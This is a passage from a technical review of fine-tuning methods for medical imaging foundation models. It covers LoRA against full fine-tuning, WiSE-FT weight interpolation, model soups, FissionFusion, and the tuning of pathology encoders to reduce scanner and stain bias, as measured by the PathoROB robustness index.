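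Changing only LoRA's rank can reverse a close result. Kutlusan and Li compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on skin lesions, running each three times. On a test set from the same archive as the training images, LoRA's Dice score was 0.004 lower than full fine-tuning's at rank 8 and 0.003 higher at rank 32. Both differences were statistically significant. Cui and colleagues don't report the rank for their segmentation models.

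The encoder also matters. Under the basic corruptions, LoRA lost 0.004 more than full fine-tuning with MedSAM, but 0.032 more with SAM-Med2D. With MedSAM, LoRA lost less on the skin, polyp and brain images, and its worse average came entirely from the optic disc and cup. The task is a less convincing explanation, because Kutlusan and Li also studied segmentation and found little difference between the two methods.

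Cui and colleagues also cite a fall in accuracy on visual grounding, where a model has to draw a box around something named in a question. After LoRA tuning, the accuracy of the medical model MedGemma fell from 65.4% to 22.3% under perturbation. They didn't fully fine-tune any model for this task, so the fall could just as easily reflect the difficulty of locating things in degraded images as a weakness of LoRA.

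Only Cui and colleagues report how corruption affected a model with a frozen image encoder. The mean score fell by 0.029 when they trained only the decoder and by 0.025 when they fine-tuned the whole model, which also scored higher before corruption. Full fine-tuning therefore did not reduce robustness to these corruptions. Doerrich and colleagues trained linear probes but give no corruption results for them.

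### Why corrupted images are not an external cohort

Blurring an internal test image changes its quality but not the patient, disease or label, so a test on blurred images leaves out other differences between hospitals, such as their patients and labelling.

Corrupting the test images can also leave a shortcut intact. In the earlier example, the portable X-ray machine's mark appears only on sick patients' images, and adding noise doesn't change that. A model that relies on the mark keeps scoring well unless the noise hides it. A corruption test could rank this model above one that had learned the true signs of disease, if those signs were faint and the noise hid them.

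The researcher also chooses the corruptions and their strength. Cui and colleagues set the strength by structural similarity, a measure of how closely two images match, where 1 means identical. Their mildest level kept similarity at 0.90–0.98, and their most severe lowered it to 0.50–0.59. This makes the corruptions comparable, but it doesn't show which level a hospital's scanner resembles.

Kahl and colleagues tested LLaVA-Med on SLAKE with both corrupted images and real shifts in the data. Switching from CT and MRI to X-rays, or asking about organ size when the model had not trained on such questions, did more harm than medium-strength corruption. A model can therefore pass a corruption test and still fail on real images. But both shifts are bigger than most hospitals would face, so the result doesn't show that corruption tests always understate the effect of moving to a new hospital. These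 tests are still useful for predicting what happens when a patient moves or a scanner produces noisy images.

### Real changes of population in SURE-VQA

Kahl and colleagues tested seven shifts, three of which changed the patient population. They trained on chest X-rays of men and tested on women, trained on white patients and tested on patients of other ethnicities, and trained on people over 60 and tested on people under 40. Of the other four shifts, one changed the kind of scan, one changed the part of the body, and two, in different datasets, changed the type of question.

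The population shifts did little harm. Fully tuned LLaVA-Med answered 75% of the fixed-choice questions correctly for both men and women. Its accuracy rose from 73% on white patients to 78% on patients of other ethnicities, and from 71% on older patients to 79% on younger ones. The accuracy of a LoRA model trained without the images fell from 59% on older patients to 35% on younger ones, which shows that typical answers differed between the two age groups.

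The one large exception was fully tuned LLaVA 1.6, whose accuracy fell from 53% on older patients to 33% on younger ones, though in a single run. Kahl and colleagues consider accuracy on this dataset too low for practical use, and they caution that the apparent robustness might not hold for better models.

All these X-rays come from MIMIC-CXR, a collection from one hospital in Boston, so the tests vary the patients but keep the same machines, staff and labelling method. They are more realistic than tests on corrupted images, but they still don't include data from another hospital.

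### LoRA at other institutions

Few studies compare LoRA with full fine-tuning on images from elsewhere. *A Few Cases Are All You Need* (2026) describes using LoRA to adapt MedSAM3, a newer segmentation model, to ten labelled scans from one dataset and testing it on another. It compares the adapted model with the untuned MedSAM3, but not with a fully fine-tuned version. *FAN-LoRA* (2026), which proposes a variant of LoRA, reports how well adapted versions of MedSAM perform on the source scans. On heart MRI, full fine-tuning averaged 85.4, LoRA 83.6 and the untuned model 72.4. LoRA didn't retain more performance than full fine-tuning in that test, but the source scans aren't an external cohort.

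The most relevant comparison comes from Kutlusan and Li, who tuned DINOv2 on 1,305 images from two polyp collections and tested it on two others, CVC-ColonDB and ETIS. They put a single linear layer of 385 weights on top of the encoder, so almost all the adaptation had to happen in the encoder. They chose every setting by internal validation. They left a third external set, CVC-T, out of some averages after discovering that all 60 of its images also appear in CVC-ColonDB. The table gives the average Dice score on the two independent sets.

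| Method | Weights trained | External Dice |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen encoder | 385 | 0.541 |
| Bias terms only | 51,841 | 0.704 |
| LoRA, rank 4 | 74,113 | 0.699 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 147,841 | 0.706 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 295,297 | 0.703 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 590,209 | 0.734 |
| Full fine-tuning | 22,056,961 | 0.722 |

Training only the bias terms, the constants that a layer adds to its output, gave most of the improvement over the frozen encoder. Full fine-tuning beat the frozen encoder by 0.181, so it did not erode robustness. However, the frozen encoder was a weak baseline, averaging just 0.75 even on the internal polyp sets.

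LoRA at rank 32 scored 0.012 higher than full fine-tuning, but this difference is within the noise. Each row comes from one run, and when Kutlusan and Li repeated a run with the same settings, an external score changed by 0.013. With three runs of each method and half as many passes through the data, LoRA scored 0.002 higher on CVC-ColonDB and 0.013 higher on ETIS. On CVC-ColonDB, LoRA covered more of each polyp than full fine-tuning did, but also more of the healthy tissue around it.

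Kutlusan and Li's breast ultrasound experiment is closer to one hospital tuning a model on its own images. They trained on 479 images from one collection and tested on two collections from other institutions. Training only the bias terms did best on both, with Dice scores of 0.734 and 0.745, compared with 0.713 and 0.705 for LoRA at rank 32. This favours training fewer weights, although only the bias-only method had its learning rate tuned for each kind of image. Raising LoRA's rank from 4 to 32, which adds trainable weights, improved the internal score by 0.046 but changed the external scores by less than 0.005.

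In an earlier run by Kutlusan and Li, full fine-tuning looked clearly worse than the alternatives. They had used one learning rate for the whole encoder and stopped after 15 passes through the data. The gap closed when they lowered the rate for the early layers, increased the rate gradually at the start of training and trained for longer. Similarly poor settings for full fine-tuning could account for some of LoRA's wins in the pathology benchmark by Lee and colleagues.

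## Averaging the weights of pretrained and fine-tuned models

LoRA and adapters limit what training can change. Weight interpolation lets full fine-tuning change every weight, then reverses part of the change. Its best-known form, WiSE-FT, comes from Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*. It computes

*θ*(α) = (1 − α)*θ*₀ + α*θ*₁,

where *θ*₀ holds all the weights before fine-tuning and *θ*₁ all the weights after it. With α = 0.25, a weight that fine-tuning moved from 0.2 to 0.6 ends up at 0.3.

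In the two-number network from the feature distortion example, let the linear probe be *θ*₀ (*v* = 2.83, *B*₁ = 0.71) and the fully tuned model be *θ*₁ (*v* = 1.33, *B*₁ = 1.51), with *B*₂ = 0.71 in both. The model halfway between them has *v* = 2.08 and *B*₁ = 1.11. For the second hospital's image, it predicts 1.47, which is closer to the correct answer of 2 than the tuned model's 0.94. But for the first hospital's image, it predicts 2.30, although both original models predicted exactly 2. This happens because the network multiplies *v* by *B*₁, and averaging each weight before multiplying gives a different result from averaging the two models' predictions.

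### When averaging works

Averaging the weights of two networks that work well can easily produce one that doesn't. Suppose a network computes *v* × *B* × *x*. It doubles its input when *v* = 1 and *B* = 2, and also when *v* = −1 and *B* = −2. Averaging these two sets of weights gives *v* = 0 and *B* = 0, so the resulting network outputs 0 for every input. Large networks have a huge number of such equivalent settings, and two networks trained from different random weights will almost never arrive at matching ones, so their average does no better than guessing.

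Models that share a starting point usually avoid this problem. Fine-tuning tends to keep the weights in the same low-error region where pretraining ended, so weighted averages of the two models' weights also have low error. On ImageNet and five shifted test sets, Wortsman and colleagues found that the averaged model was always at least as accurate as the corresponding weighted average of the two models' accuracies. At some values of α, it was more accurate than either model.

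Averaging the weights of the pretrained and fine-tuned models can produce a model that beats both, because the two make different mistakes. When fine-tuning has changed only the head, averaging the weights gives the same result as averaging the outputs, so the more confident model determines the prediction when the two disagree. The fine-tuned model was more confident on ImageNet, and the pretrained model was more confident on the shifted images.

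Fine-tuning can also move the model out of the basin, for example if the learning rate is too high. *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023) suggests that this is why an intermediate α no longer worked well with its training method.

### Results on photographs and birds

The original experiments fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet. The table gives accuracy for its ViT-L/14 encoder.

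| Model | ImageNet | Average of five shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP before any training | 76.6% | 73.4% |
| Only the head trained | 85.2% | 72.6% |
| Full fine-tuning | 86.2% | 68.6% |
| WiSE-FT, α = 0.5 | 86.8% | 76.9% |

Full fine-tuning reduced robustness by either comparison, and averaging more than recovered the loss without lowering ImageNet accuracy. Averaging also made the choice of learning rate matter less. With the smaller ViT-B/16 encoder, two learning rates gave ImageNet scores only 0.3 points apart, but accuracy on the shifted sets differed by as much as 8 points. Averaging recovered the accuracy lost at the higher rate, and no learning rate alone did as well as the best averaged models.

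A more recent test, also non-medical, showed a similar recovery. In *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Onda, Bailey and Farrell (2026) trained a large CLIP-style model to match photographs of 200 bird species to their names, then tested it on 348 other species.

| α | Species used in training | Other species |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (before tuning) | 88.8% | 82.9% |
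| 0.25 | 90.9% | 83.6% |
| 0.5 | 91.5% | 82.3% |
| 0.75 | 91.4% | 78.1% |
| 1 (fully tuned) | 91.1% | 71.6% |

In a test by Onda and colleagues, fine-tuning a model on some bird species lowered its score on other species by 11.4 points. Averaging the pretrained and fine-tuned weights equally recovered 10.7 of those points and gave a slightly higher score on the training species. However, they tested only one encoder with one random seed, and moving to a new hospital is a different kind of change, because the diagnoses stay the same while the images change. The model was also good at naming birds before fine-tuning, whereas CLIP is rarely good at naming medical diagnoses without it.

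### Encoders without a text head

*Rethinking Weight Decay for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models* (2024) describes WiSE-FT as applying only to models that can classify without further training. CLIP can do this through its text head, but most medical encoders were trained on images alone, so they have no usable classifier for the pretrained endpoint of the average (α = 0).

The usual solution is to train a linear probe and use it as *θ*₀. Singh and colleagues did this on Camelyon17, averaging a probe with the LP-FT model fine-tuned from it. LP-FT suits this purpose because its head starts from the probe's, so the two models' heads match as well as their encoders. If full fine-tuning started from a different random head, only the encoders would share a starting point.

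When a probe replaces the text head, interpolating between the model with the frozen encoder and the fully tuned model can still undo feature distortion. But both models have heads fitted to the same hospital's labels, so if the probe relies on a scanner mark, every interpolated model may rely on it too. A text head has never been fitted to that hospital's labels, which makes it a better starting point when it works at all.

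The pretrained model can also be a classifier from earlier training. Wortsman and colleagues used a network pretrained on labelled photographs and matched its categories to ImageNet's by hand. At α = 0.8, the interpolated model beat the fully tuned model by 2.2 points on shifted images and stayed within 0.2 points of it on ImageNet. A team could do the same with a chest X-ray classifier that already predicts the diagnosis they need.

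### Choosing α

Wortsman and colleagues recommend α = 0.5 when nothing is known about the new setting. A hospital can also compare several values on its own validation images without further training. Picking the value that scores highest on those images is risky, though, because the score barely changes over a wide range of α. In a second bird run, in which the training text also described each species, α = 0.75 scored 0.02 points higher than α = 0.5 on the training species but 2 points lower on the others.

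A more cautious rule is to take the smallest α whose internal score is within, say, one point of the best. In both bird runs, the rule would have selected 0.25, which had the highest score on the other species. On Camelyon17, it would have kept CLIP fully tuned, because halfway interpolation sharply lowered internal accuracy. The rule fits these results partly because it was based on them, so it needs testing on other data.

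Choosing α with labels from the new hospital can work better, but that hospital's images then no longer form an external cohort. The advantage may be small because α is only one number. In the ImageNet experiments, choosing the best α on the shifted test sets themselves raised average accuracy on those sets from 76.9% to 77.4%. The risk of overestimating performance grows as more settings are chosen this way.

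In *MedSAMix*, Yang, Su and colleagues (2025) merged the Segment Anything Model (SAM) with its medical versions. They used 20% of the labelled images in each target dataset to search for a separate merging method and settings for each group of layers, then tested the result on the other 80%. They report an improvement of 6.67% when they optimised the merge for one task at a time, but the unmerged models had used none of the labels from the search. On blood vessels, the merged model's Dice score was 60.7, while nnU-Net, trained on the same 20%, reached 85.9.

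Still, merging seems able to restore lost abilities. On the brain's lateral ventricles, the original SAM scored 74.7, MedSAM 27.5, and the merged model 75.7. Yang and colleagues can't say how well the merged model would have done at a hospital that supplied no labels for the search.

### WiSE-FT on medical images

WiSE-FT itself has rarely been tested on medical images. It remains a standard baseline in work on photographs, including *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026). In *T3*, Imam, Wang and colleagues (2025) described weight interpolation as untested for medical vision-language models under diagnostic conditions, then ran what seems to be the closest test so far.

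One study fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/16 separately on four small datasets and averaged the weights of each fine-tuned model with those of the original CLIP at α = 0.5. It tested each model on held-out images from the same dataset and on a second dataset.

| Images | Test set | CLIP before tuning | Fully tuned | Halfway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | Same dataset | 16.2% | 98.7% | 24.2% |
| | Second dataset | 13.7% | 31.2% | 7.3% |
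| Breast | Same dataset | 59.0% | 83.3% | 78.9% |
| | Second dataset | 46.2% | 54.6% | 46.2% |
| Fundus photographs | Same dataset | 43.5% | 58.8% | 44.0% |
| | Second dataset | 78.3% | 39.1% | 79.1% |
| Retinal OCT | Same dataset | 23.9% | 83.9% | 64.4% |
| | Second dataset | 30.8% | 29.8% | 23.4% |

Averaging helped only on the second fundus dataset, where it appears to have doubled the tuned model's accuracy, but that gain is doubtful. On the first fundus dataset, CLIP scored exactly 43.5% on the original photographs, the noisy copies and the pixelated copies, so it was probably giving almost every eye the same grade. The halfway model also scored 43.5% on both sets of degraded copies. If one label is very common in the second dataset, a model could reach 79% there by nearly always choosing that label, without recognising any disease.

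The other second datasets are poor stand-ins for data from another hospital. The two blood-cell datasets come from the same source and differ mainly in cropping and resolution, and the same is true of the two OCT datasets. The breast models were trained on ultrasound images and tested on mammograms.

The blood-cell result shows how badly halfway interpolation can fail. The pretrained and fine-tuned models' internal accuracies average 57%, but the halfway model's was only 24%, so there was no low-error path between the two models like the one Wortsman and colleagues found on ImageNet. CLIP's text head performed close to chance here, as it did on Camelyon17.

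Imam and colleagues propose setting α separately for each image, without labels, based on how much the two models disagree. Their formula keeps α between 0.50 and 0.67 unless the tuned model is very confident, in which case another rule adds 0.5, which means using the tuned model alone. Their method averaged 58.1% on the second datasets and degraded images, compared with 55.0% for the tuned models. The whole gain came from the fundus photographs, and the method was 0.2 to 0.4 points worse on the other three kinds of image.

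### Model soups

A model soup averages the weights of several fine-tuned models and leaves out the pretrained one. In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/32 on ImageNet 72 times with different settings. A uniform soup averages all the models. A greedy soup starts with the model that scores best on validation data, then tries adding the others from best to worst, keeping each only if it doesn't lower the soup's validation score.

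| Model | ImageNet | Average of five shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 80.4% | 47.8% |
| Uniform soup | 80.0% | 51.5% |
| Greedy soup | 81.0% | 50.8% |

Model soups average out quirks of individual training runs, which can help at other hospitals. But a shortcut that every run learned will stay in the average. Interpolating with the pretrained model at least includes weights that never learned the shortcut.

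Hospitals that can't share images could in principle each fine-tune a model and average the weights. According to *The Mean is the Mirage* (2026), a study of medical models trained on separate sources, simple averaging often makes the weights interfere with each other when the training data differ.

### FissionFusion

Sanjeev, Zhaksylyk and colleagues (2024) found in *FissionFusion* that ordinary soups did poorly on medical images. For each dataset, they used LP-FT to train 48 models with a ResNet-50 and another 48 with DeiT-B, a vision transformer, using eight learning rates, three strengths of augmentation and two random seeds. In 6 of the 10 medical combinations of dataset and architecture, the greedy soup scored exactly the same as the best single model, presumably because adding any other model didn't improve it.

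Sanjeev and colleagues blame rough error landscapes. Their plots show a smooth bowl for photographs, but many small dips where a model could get stuck for chest X-rays, retinas and skin lesions. Part of the roughness may come from small validation sets, since they measured the retinal landscape on a tenth of APTOS, about 366 images. Their learning rates also ranged from 0.0000001 to 0.001, so some models had probably barely trained and others may have left the basin. The uniform soup also lost 5 to 11 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10, a dataset of ordinary photographs.

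FissionFusion fine-tunes only eight models, one per learning rate. It then trains each a little longer while repeatedly raising and lowering the learning rate, and saves a copy at each of the rate's five low points. Raising the rate helps a model escape a small dip in the loss, and the saved copies stay close enough together to average well. FissionFusion first averages each fine-tuned model with its five copies, then combines the eight averages greedily. By a rough count, this takes less than a quarter as many passes through the data as training 48 models separately.

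| Method | HAM10000 recall, ResNet-50 | HAM10000 recall, DeiT-B | CheXpert AUROC, ResNet-50 | CheXpert AUROC, DeiT-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform soup | 0.570 | 0.143 | 0.575 | 0.718 |
| Greedy soup | 0.607 | 0.649 | 0.844 | 0.807 |
| FissionFusion, best single model | 0.661 | 0.639 | 0.843 | 0.862 |
| FissionFusion, greedy within families | 0.661 | 0.639 | 0.849 | 0.864 |
| FissionFusion, uniform within families | 0.682 | 0.650 | 0.835 | 0.761 |

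HAM10000 is a collection of skin-lesion images in seven classes. With DeiT-B, the uniform soup's recall was 0.143, or one-seventh, which is what a model would score by giving every lesion the same diagnosis.

Sanjeev and colleagues report gains of around 6% over ordinary soups on HAM10000 and CheXpert. Each gain appears with only one of the two networks, and averaging contributed almost nothing to either gain. The best single model from the new training procedure already had the full gain of 0.054 on HAM10000 and 0.055 of the 0.058 gain on CheXpert. Uniform averaging within families added another 0.020 on HAM10000 with ResNet-50 but lost 0.10 on CheXpert with DeiT-B.

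They tested the CheXpert models externally on MIMIC-CXR, and the APTOS models on EyePACS, Messidor and Messidor-2. They plot the scores but don't tabulate them, and report that in almost all cases one of the two hierarchical versions matched or beat the greedy soup. Taking whichever version did better overstates the method's performance, since a hospital would have to choose one beforehand. They also used only a tenth of Messidor-2, about 174 photographs.

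Every model in these comparisons had a fully tuned encoder, so the external scores can't show whether tuning reduced robustness or whether averaging restored it. All the runs started from the same linear probe, which would have provided the missing baseline and could have been averaged with the tuned models without further training.

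## Fine-tuning pathology models to ignore scanner and stain differences

Weight interpolation partly undoes fine-tuning, which makes sense if the pretrained encoder is more robust than the tuned one. In pathology it may not be, because a pretrained encoder's features often depend heavily on which laboratory stained and scanned the slide. Two 2026 studies trained pathology encoders further to reduce this dependence, without using diagnostic labels. Every encoder became more robust by the measure both studies used.

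### The laboratory's signature in frozen features

In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) tested how easily frozen features reveal a slide's origin. They used 2,000 patches from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a large public collection. The patches covered five cancer types and five medical centres. A simple classifier using features from Phikon-v2, a pathology encoder, identified the centre with 99.3% accuracy and the cancer type with 83.0%.

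They also classified each patch by its nearest neighbours, the patches with the most similar features. When this gave the wrong cancer type with Phikon-v2, the closest neighbours of that wrong type came from the patch's own centre in over 95% of cases, compared with 20% expected by chance.

In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues found the same problem in lymph node images from five Dutch hospitals. They clustered Phikon-v2's features without labels, then compared the clusters with the hospitals and with the presence of tumour. Their measure, the adjusted Rand index, is 1 when two groupings match perfectly and about 0 when they match no better than chance. It was 0.46 for hospital and 0.00 for tumour.

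Three of the hospitals used the same model of scanner, and their images formed a single cluster. The other two hospitals each used a different scanner, and the images from each formed a separate cluster. Much of the difference between hospitals in these features therefore seems to come from the scanner, although staining probably contributes too.

A classifier on a frozen encoder can use this signature as a shortcut. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute, describes a model that confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because the patch came from a hospital the model associated with healthy tissue.

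### Counting neighbours with the PathoROB index

PathoROB is a benchmark that measures how strongly such signatures shape an encoder's features. Kömen, de Jong and colleagues built it from images of 28 tissue classes from 34 medical centres (*Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, 2025). Its main score, the robustness index, comes from counting nearest neighbours. The invented example below sorts the 11 nearest neighbours of a tumour patch from hospital A.

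| Neighbour | Number | Use in the index |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour, hospital A | 6 | Ignored |
| Tumour, another hospital | 3 | Counts for biology |
| Normal tissue, hospital A | 1 | Counts for the hospital |
| Normal tissue, another hospital | 1 | Ignored |

The index is the share of counted neighbours that match on biology, here 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75. It excludes tumour patches from hospital A, because either the shared class or the shared hospital could explain why they are close, and normal patches from other hospitals, because they share neither. The full index adds up the counts for all patches before dividing.

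*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a prostate cancer benchmark, reports that the 20 encoders in PathoROB scored between 0.463 and 0.877. Kömen and colleagues found that correcting the images or features afterwards considerably reduced the resulting diagnostic errors but did not eliminate them.

Pretraining on pathology slides doesn't guarantee a high index. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens calculated the index for 20 pathology encoders on PathoROB's lymph node images in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* (2026). Phikon-v2 scored 0.019, so only about one in 50 counted neighbours matched on biology. DINOv2, which was trained on everyday photographs, scored 0.561, higher than 12 of the pathology encoders.

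Grisi and colleagues also found a weakness in the index. On the lymph node images, only 10–46% of patches had any countable neighbour among their nearest 11, so the scores of two encoders can describe different patches. They propose a margin that covers every patch:

margin = (*d*(hospital) − *d*(biology)) / (*d*(hospital) + *d*(biology)).

Here *d*(biology) is the average distance to the five nearest patches of the same class from other hospitals, and *d*(hospital) is the average distance to the five nearest patches of another class from the same hospital. If *d*(biology) is 0.2 and *d*(hospital) is 0.3, the margin is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. This is also the median margin for Virchow2, one of the two best encoders by this measure. Even with Virchow2, 13% of patches had a margin of zero or below, compared with 93% for Phikon-v2. The two measures rank the encoders almost identically, so the index still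 works as a rough guide.

### Training on the same tissue under many scanners and stains

SPECTRA, from *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), is the more fully documented of the two methods. Its training data come from PLISM, a public collection made from a block containing 46 types of human tissue. PLISM's creators cut the block into thin sections, stained them in 13 ways and scanned them on seven scanners, giving 91 stain-scanner combinations. Software then aligned the slides so that each of 16,278 positions shows corresponding tissue in every combination. SPECTRA's developers kept two scanners and three stains for testing, which left 50 combinations for training.

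Each training step uses images of 900 positions in two of these combinations of scanner and stain, such as one stain on two scanners. The encoder has to produce features that match each image from the first combination to the image of the same position among the 900 from the second, and vice versa. All 900 candidates share a scanner and a stain, so recognising either one doesn't help to find the match.

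For each image, the basic loss, known as InfoNCE, is

−log( exp(*s*₊/0.07) / Σ exp(*s*ⱼ/0.07) ),

where *s*ⱼ is the similarity between the image's features and those of candidate *j*, *s*₊ is the similarity to the correct match, and the sum runs over all the candidates. With only two candidates, similarities of 0.8 for the match and 0.7 for the other image give a loss of 0.21. Raising the match's similarity to 0.9 lowers the loss to 0.06. Training therefore brings images of the same tissue together across scanners and stains while keeping different tissue apart. Without the second part, an encoder could succeed by giving every image the same features.

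SPECTRA applies this loss to two summaries of each image's features and weights other images of similar tissue differently in each. It trains rank-32 LoRA corrections amounting to 2.7–4.4% of the encoder's weights. It also trains small extra networks used to calculate the loss, then discards them. Training ran for 500 steps, but the developers kept versions from steps 100 to 200, which they chose by PathoROB index.

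Filiot and colleagues describe their method only as a lightweight fine-tuning step that needs no labels. They applied it to ten encoders and released two of the fine-tuned versions. Their preprint has no method section and, as SPECTRA's developers point out, doesn't specify the training data, how any images were paired, the loss or which weights were trained. Other researchers can therefore test the released encoders but can't repeat the training.

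Augmentation is a simpler approach. Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*, trained DoRA, a variant of LoRA, on strongly augmented images. They found fewer signs of dataset-specific information in the resulting features, but say only that these "may" be more robust.

### How much the index improved

After Filiot and colleagues tuned Phikon-v2, its clusters matched tumour and normal tissue instead of hospitals. The adjusted Rand index rose from 0.00 to 0.67 for tumour status and fell from 0.46 to 0.01 for hospital. The tuning used no images from these five hospitals, so the encoder had not simply memorised their scanners and stains.

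The two studies tuned five of the same encoders and reached similar scores. The table gives the PathoROB index averaged over three datasets. The starting values come from the SPECTRA study, and Filiot and colleagues' starting values differ from them by at most 0.011.

| Encoder | Before tuning | Tuned by Filiot and colleagues | Tuned with SPECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.470 | 0.806 | 0.836 |
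| Midnight-12k | 0.759 | 0.924 | 0.908 |
| Virchow2 | 0.861 | 0.918 | 0.909 |
| H-optimus-0 | 0.800 | 0.917 | 0.906 |
| UNI2-h | 0.757 | 0.908 | 0.907 |

The weakest encoders generally gained most, but not all of them caught up. Filiot and colleagues raised the older Phikon's index on the lymph node images from 0.011 to only 0.244, so the counted neighbours still reflected mainly the hospital.

SPECTRA's scores are somewhat inflated because its developers used PathoROB to choose which version of each encoder to keep. But that choice can't explain most of Phikon-v2's gain. In a separate series of single runs with larger batches, the model's index was still between 0.802 and 0.824 after 750 steps, far above the original 0.470.

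The developers also tested matching on PLISM's held-out scanners and stains, which they had not used to choose between versions. Given 256 candidates, the untuned encoders matched the same tissue across scanners 75–98% of the time, and the tuned ones did so over 99% of the time. Across stains, the range rose from 56–83% to 88–93%. The test used tissue positions that also appeared in training, so it shows that the encoders could handle new scanners and stains, but not whether they could handle new tissue.

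Filiot and colleagues tried to locate the change that tuning made inside H-optimus-0. Before tuning, its features for the same tissue on different scanners formed clouds of similar shape, shifted relative to one another, so subtracting each scanner's average shift could reduce the differences. Tuning also made intermediate layers better at matching tissue across scanners, and the encoder reached a given accuracy about eight blocks earlier. They conclude that correcting the final features can't fully solve the problem. The experiment supports this only indirectly, because it doesn't compare the tuned encoder with an untuned one whose shifts have been subtracted.

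### Diagnostic and other tasks

An encoder could achieve a high index and still lose information that pathologists need, so both studies also trained small models on the frozen features for other tasks. Filiot and colleagues report a 43% rise in overall performance, calculated from the encoders' ranks on three benchmarks. The scores themselves changed much less. The average over 63 slide-level tasks, such as predicting mutations and survival, rose from 54.9 to 56.6. The average correlation between measured gene activity and predictions from tissue images rose from 0.398 to 0.411.

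The third benchmark, THUNDER, covers classification and other tasks on small image patches. The average linear-probe score across the ten encoders barely changed, from 83.2 to 83.3; six encoders improved and four got worse. About 60% of the improvement in THUNDER's combined ranks came from resistance to images deliberately altered to cause errors, a problem that changing hospitals does not normally cause.

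SPECTRA produced a similar pattern. Average AUROC over 38 slide-level tasks rose for all seven encoders, by 0.009 to 0.038, while linear-probe scores on THUNDER changed by between −0.4 and +1.7 points. But the averages include some clear losses, such as in grading squamous cell carcinoma of the lung, where AUROC fell with every encoder, by as much as 0.085 with Phikon-v2. Pathology reports include tumour grade, so a laboratory that needs it would have reason to check the tuned encoder before switching.

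SPECTRA also made classes less distinct on TCGA. Class purity, the share of a patch's nearest neighbours that belong to its own class, fell by 0.010 to 0.030 for all seven encoders. On a separate TCGA task with 32 classes, scores fell in 20 of 21 comparisons, by an average of 5 points.

These losses could mean that the encoders stopped using the site as a shortcut to the cancer type, since each TCGA site code stands for one institution and one cancer type. The losses could also mean that tuning removed useful biological information. PLISM's different stains are on neighbouring tissue sections, which don't contain exactly the same cells, so training an encoder to treat the sections as identical may teach it to ignore some real differences. SPECTRA's developers say their experiments can't distinguish between the two explanations.

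Calibration worsened for four of the seven encoders. On a small breast cancer dataset with 132 test images, UNI2-h's calibration error rose from 8.4 to 23.4 percentage points even though its classification score improved.

### Does a higher index help at another hospital?

Most of the downstream tasks use different parts of the same collections for training and testing. They show that the tuned features remain useful, but not how well a diagnostic classifier trained at one hospital works at another. SPECTRA's developers acknowledge that their evidence doesn't measure diagnostic accuracy across centres, and Filiot and colleagues call the index a useful proxy.

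Grisi and colleagues provide some evidence that the proxy is relevant. They trained linear probes on frozen features while making the hospital increasingly predictive of the diagnosis in the training data. Encoders with higher margins lost less accuracy. On the lymph node images, the rank correlation between an encoder's margin and how well its accuracy held up was 0.88 at hospitals included in training and 0.64 at hospitals left out. But the encoders also differ in size and pretraining, so raising one encoder's index by tuning might not bring the same benefit.

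*Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation on the performance of pathology foundation models* (Chai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the diagnosis of soft tissue tumours under real changes in stain and scanner. Several foundation models performed well despite these changes, particularly when the training set included a few slides with varied stains. A hospital may therefore get part of the benefit by restaining or rescanning some of its own slides for training, without retraining an encoder on PLISM.

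The two tuning studies show that the effect of fine-tuning depends on its data and objective. PLISM contains images of the same tissue under many stain and scanner conditions, and the loss penalises an encoder for representing that tissue differently across them. Freezing an encoder keeps whatever site signature it learned in pretraining. Neither result means that tuning on one hospital's diagnostic labels is safe, because those labels usually come with one laboratory's stains and few scanners, so the model could learn shortcuts.

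The two-number network from the shortcut example shows how diagnostic tuning could undo the improvement. Its encoder originally responded weakly to the scanner mark, with *B* = (1, 0.1). Suppose that training on matched images removes this response, so that *B* = (1, 0). A linear probe trained on the patient with both the disease sign and the mark, *x* = (1, 1) and *y* = 2, then gives the mark no weight. But full fine-tuning on the same patient, with the head starting at 0, again adds equal amounts to both encoder weights. The resulting model gives the sign a weight of 1.54 and the mark 0.46, almost as much as the 0.52 the mark received with the original encoder. Neither study fully fine-tuned its improved encoders on one hospital's diagnoses, so we don't know how much of the improvement would survive in a real network.
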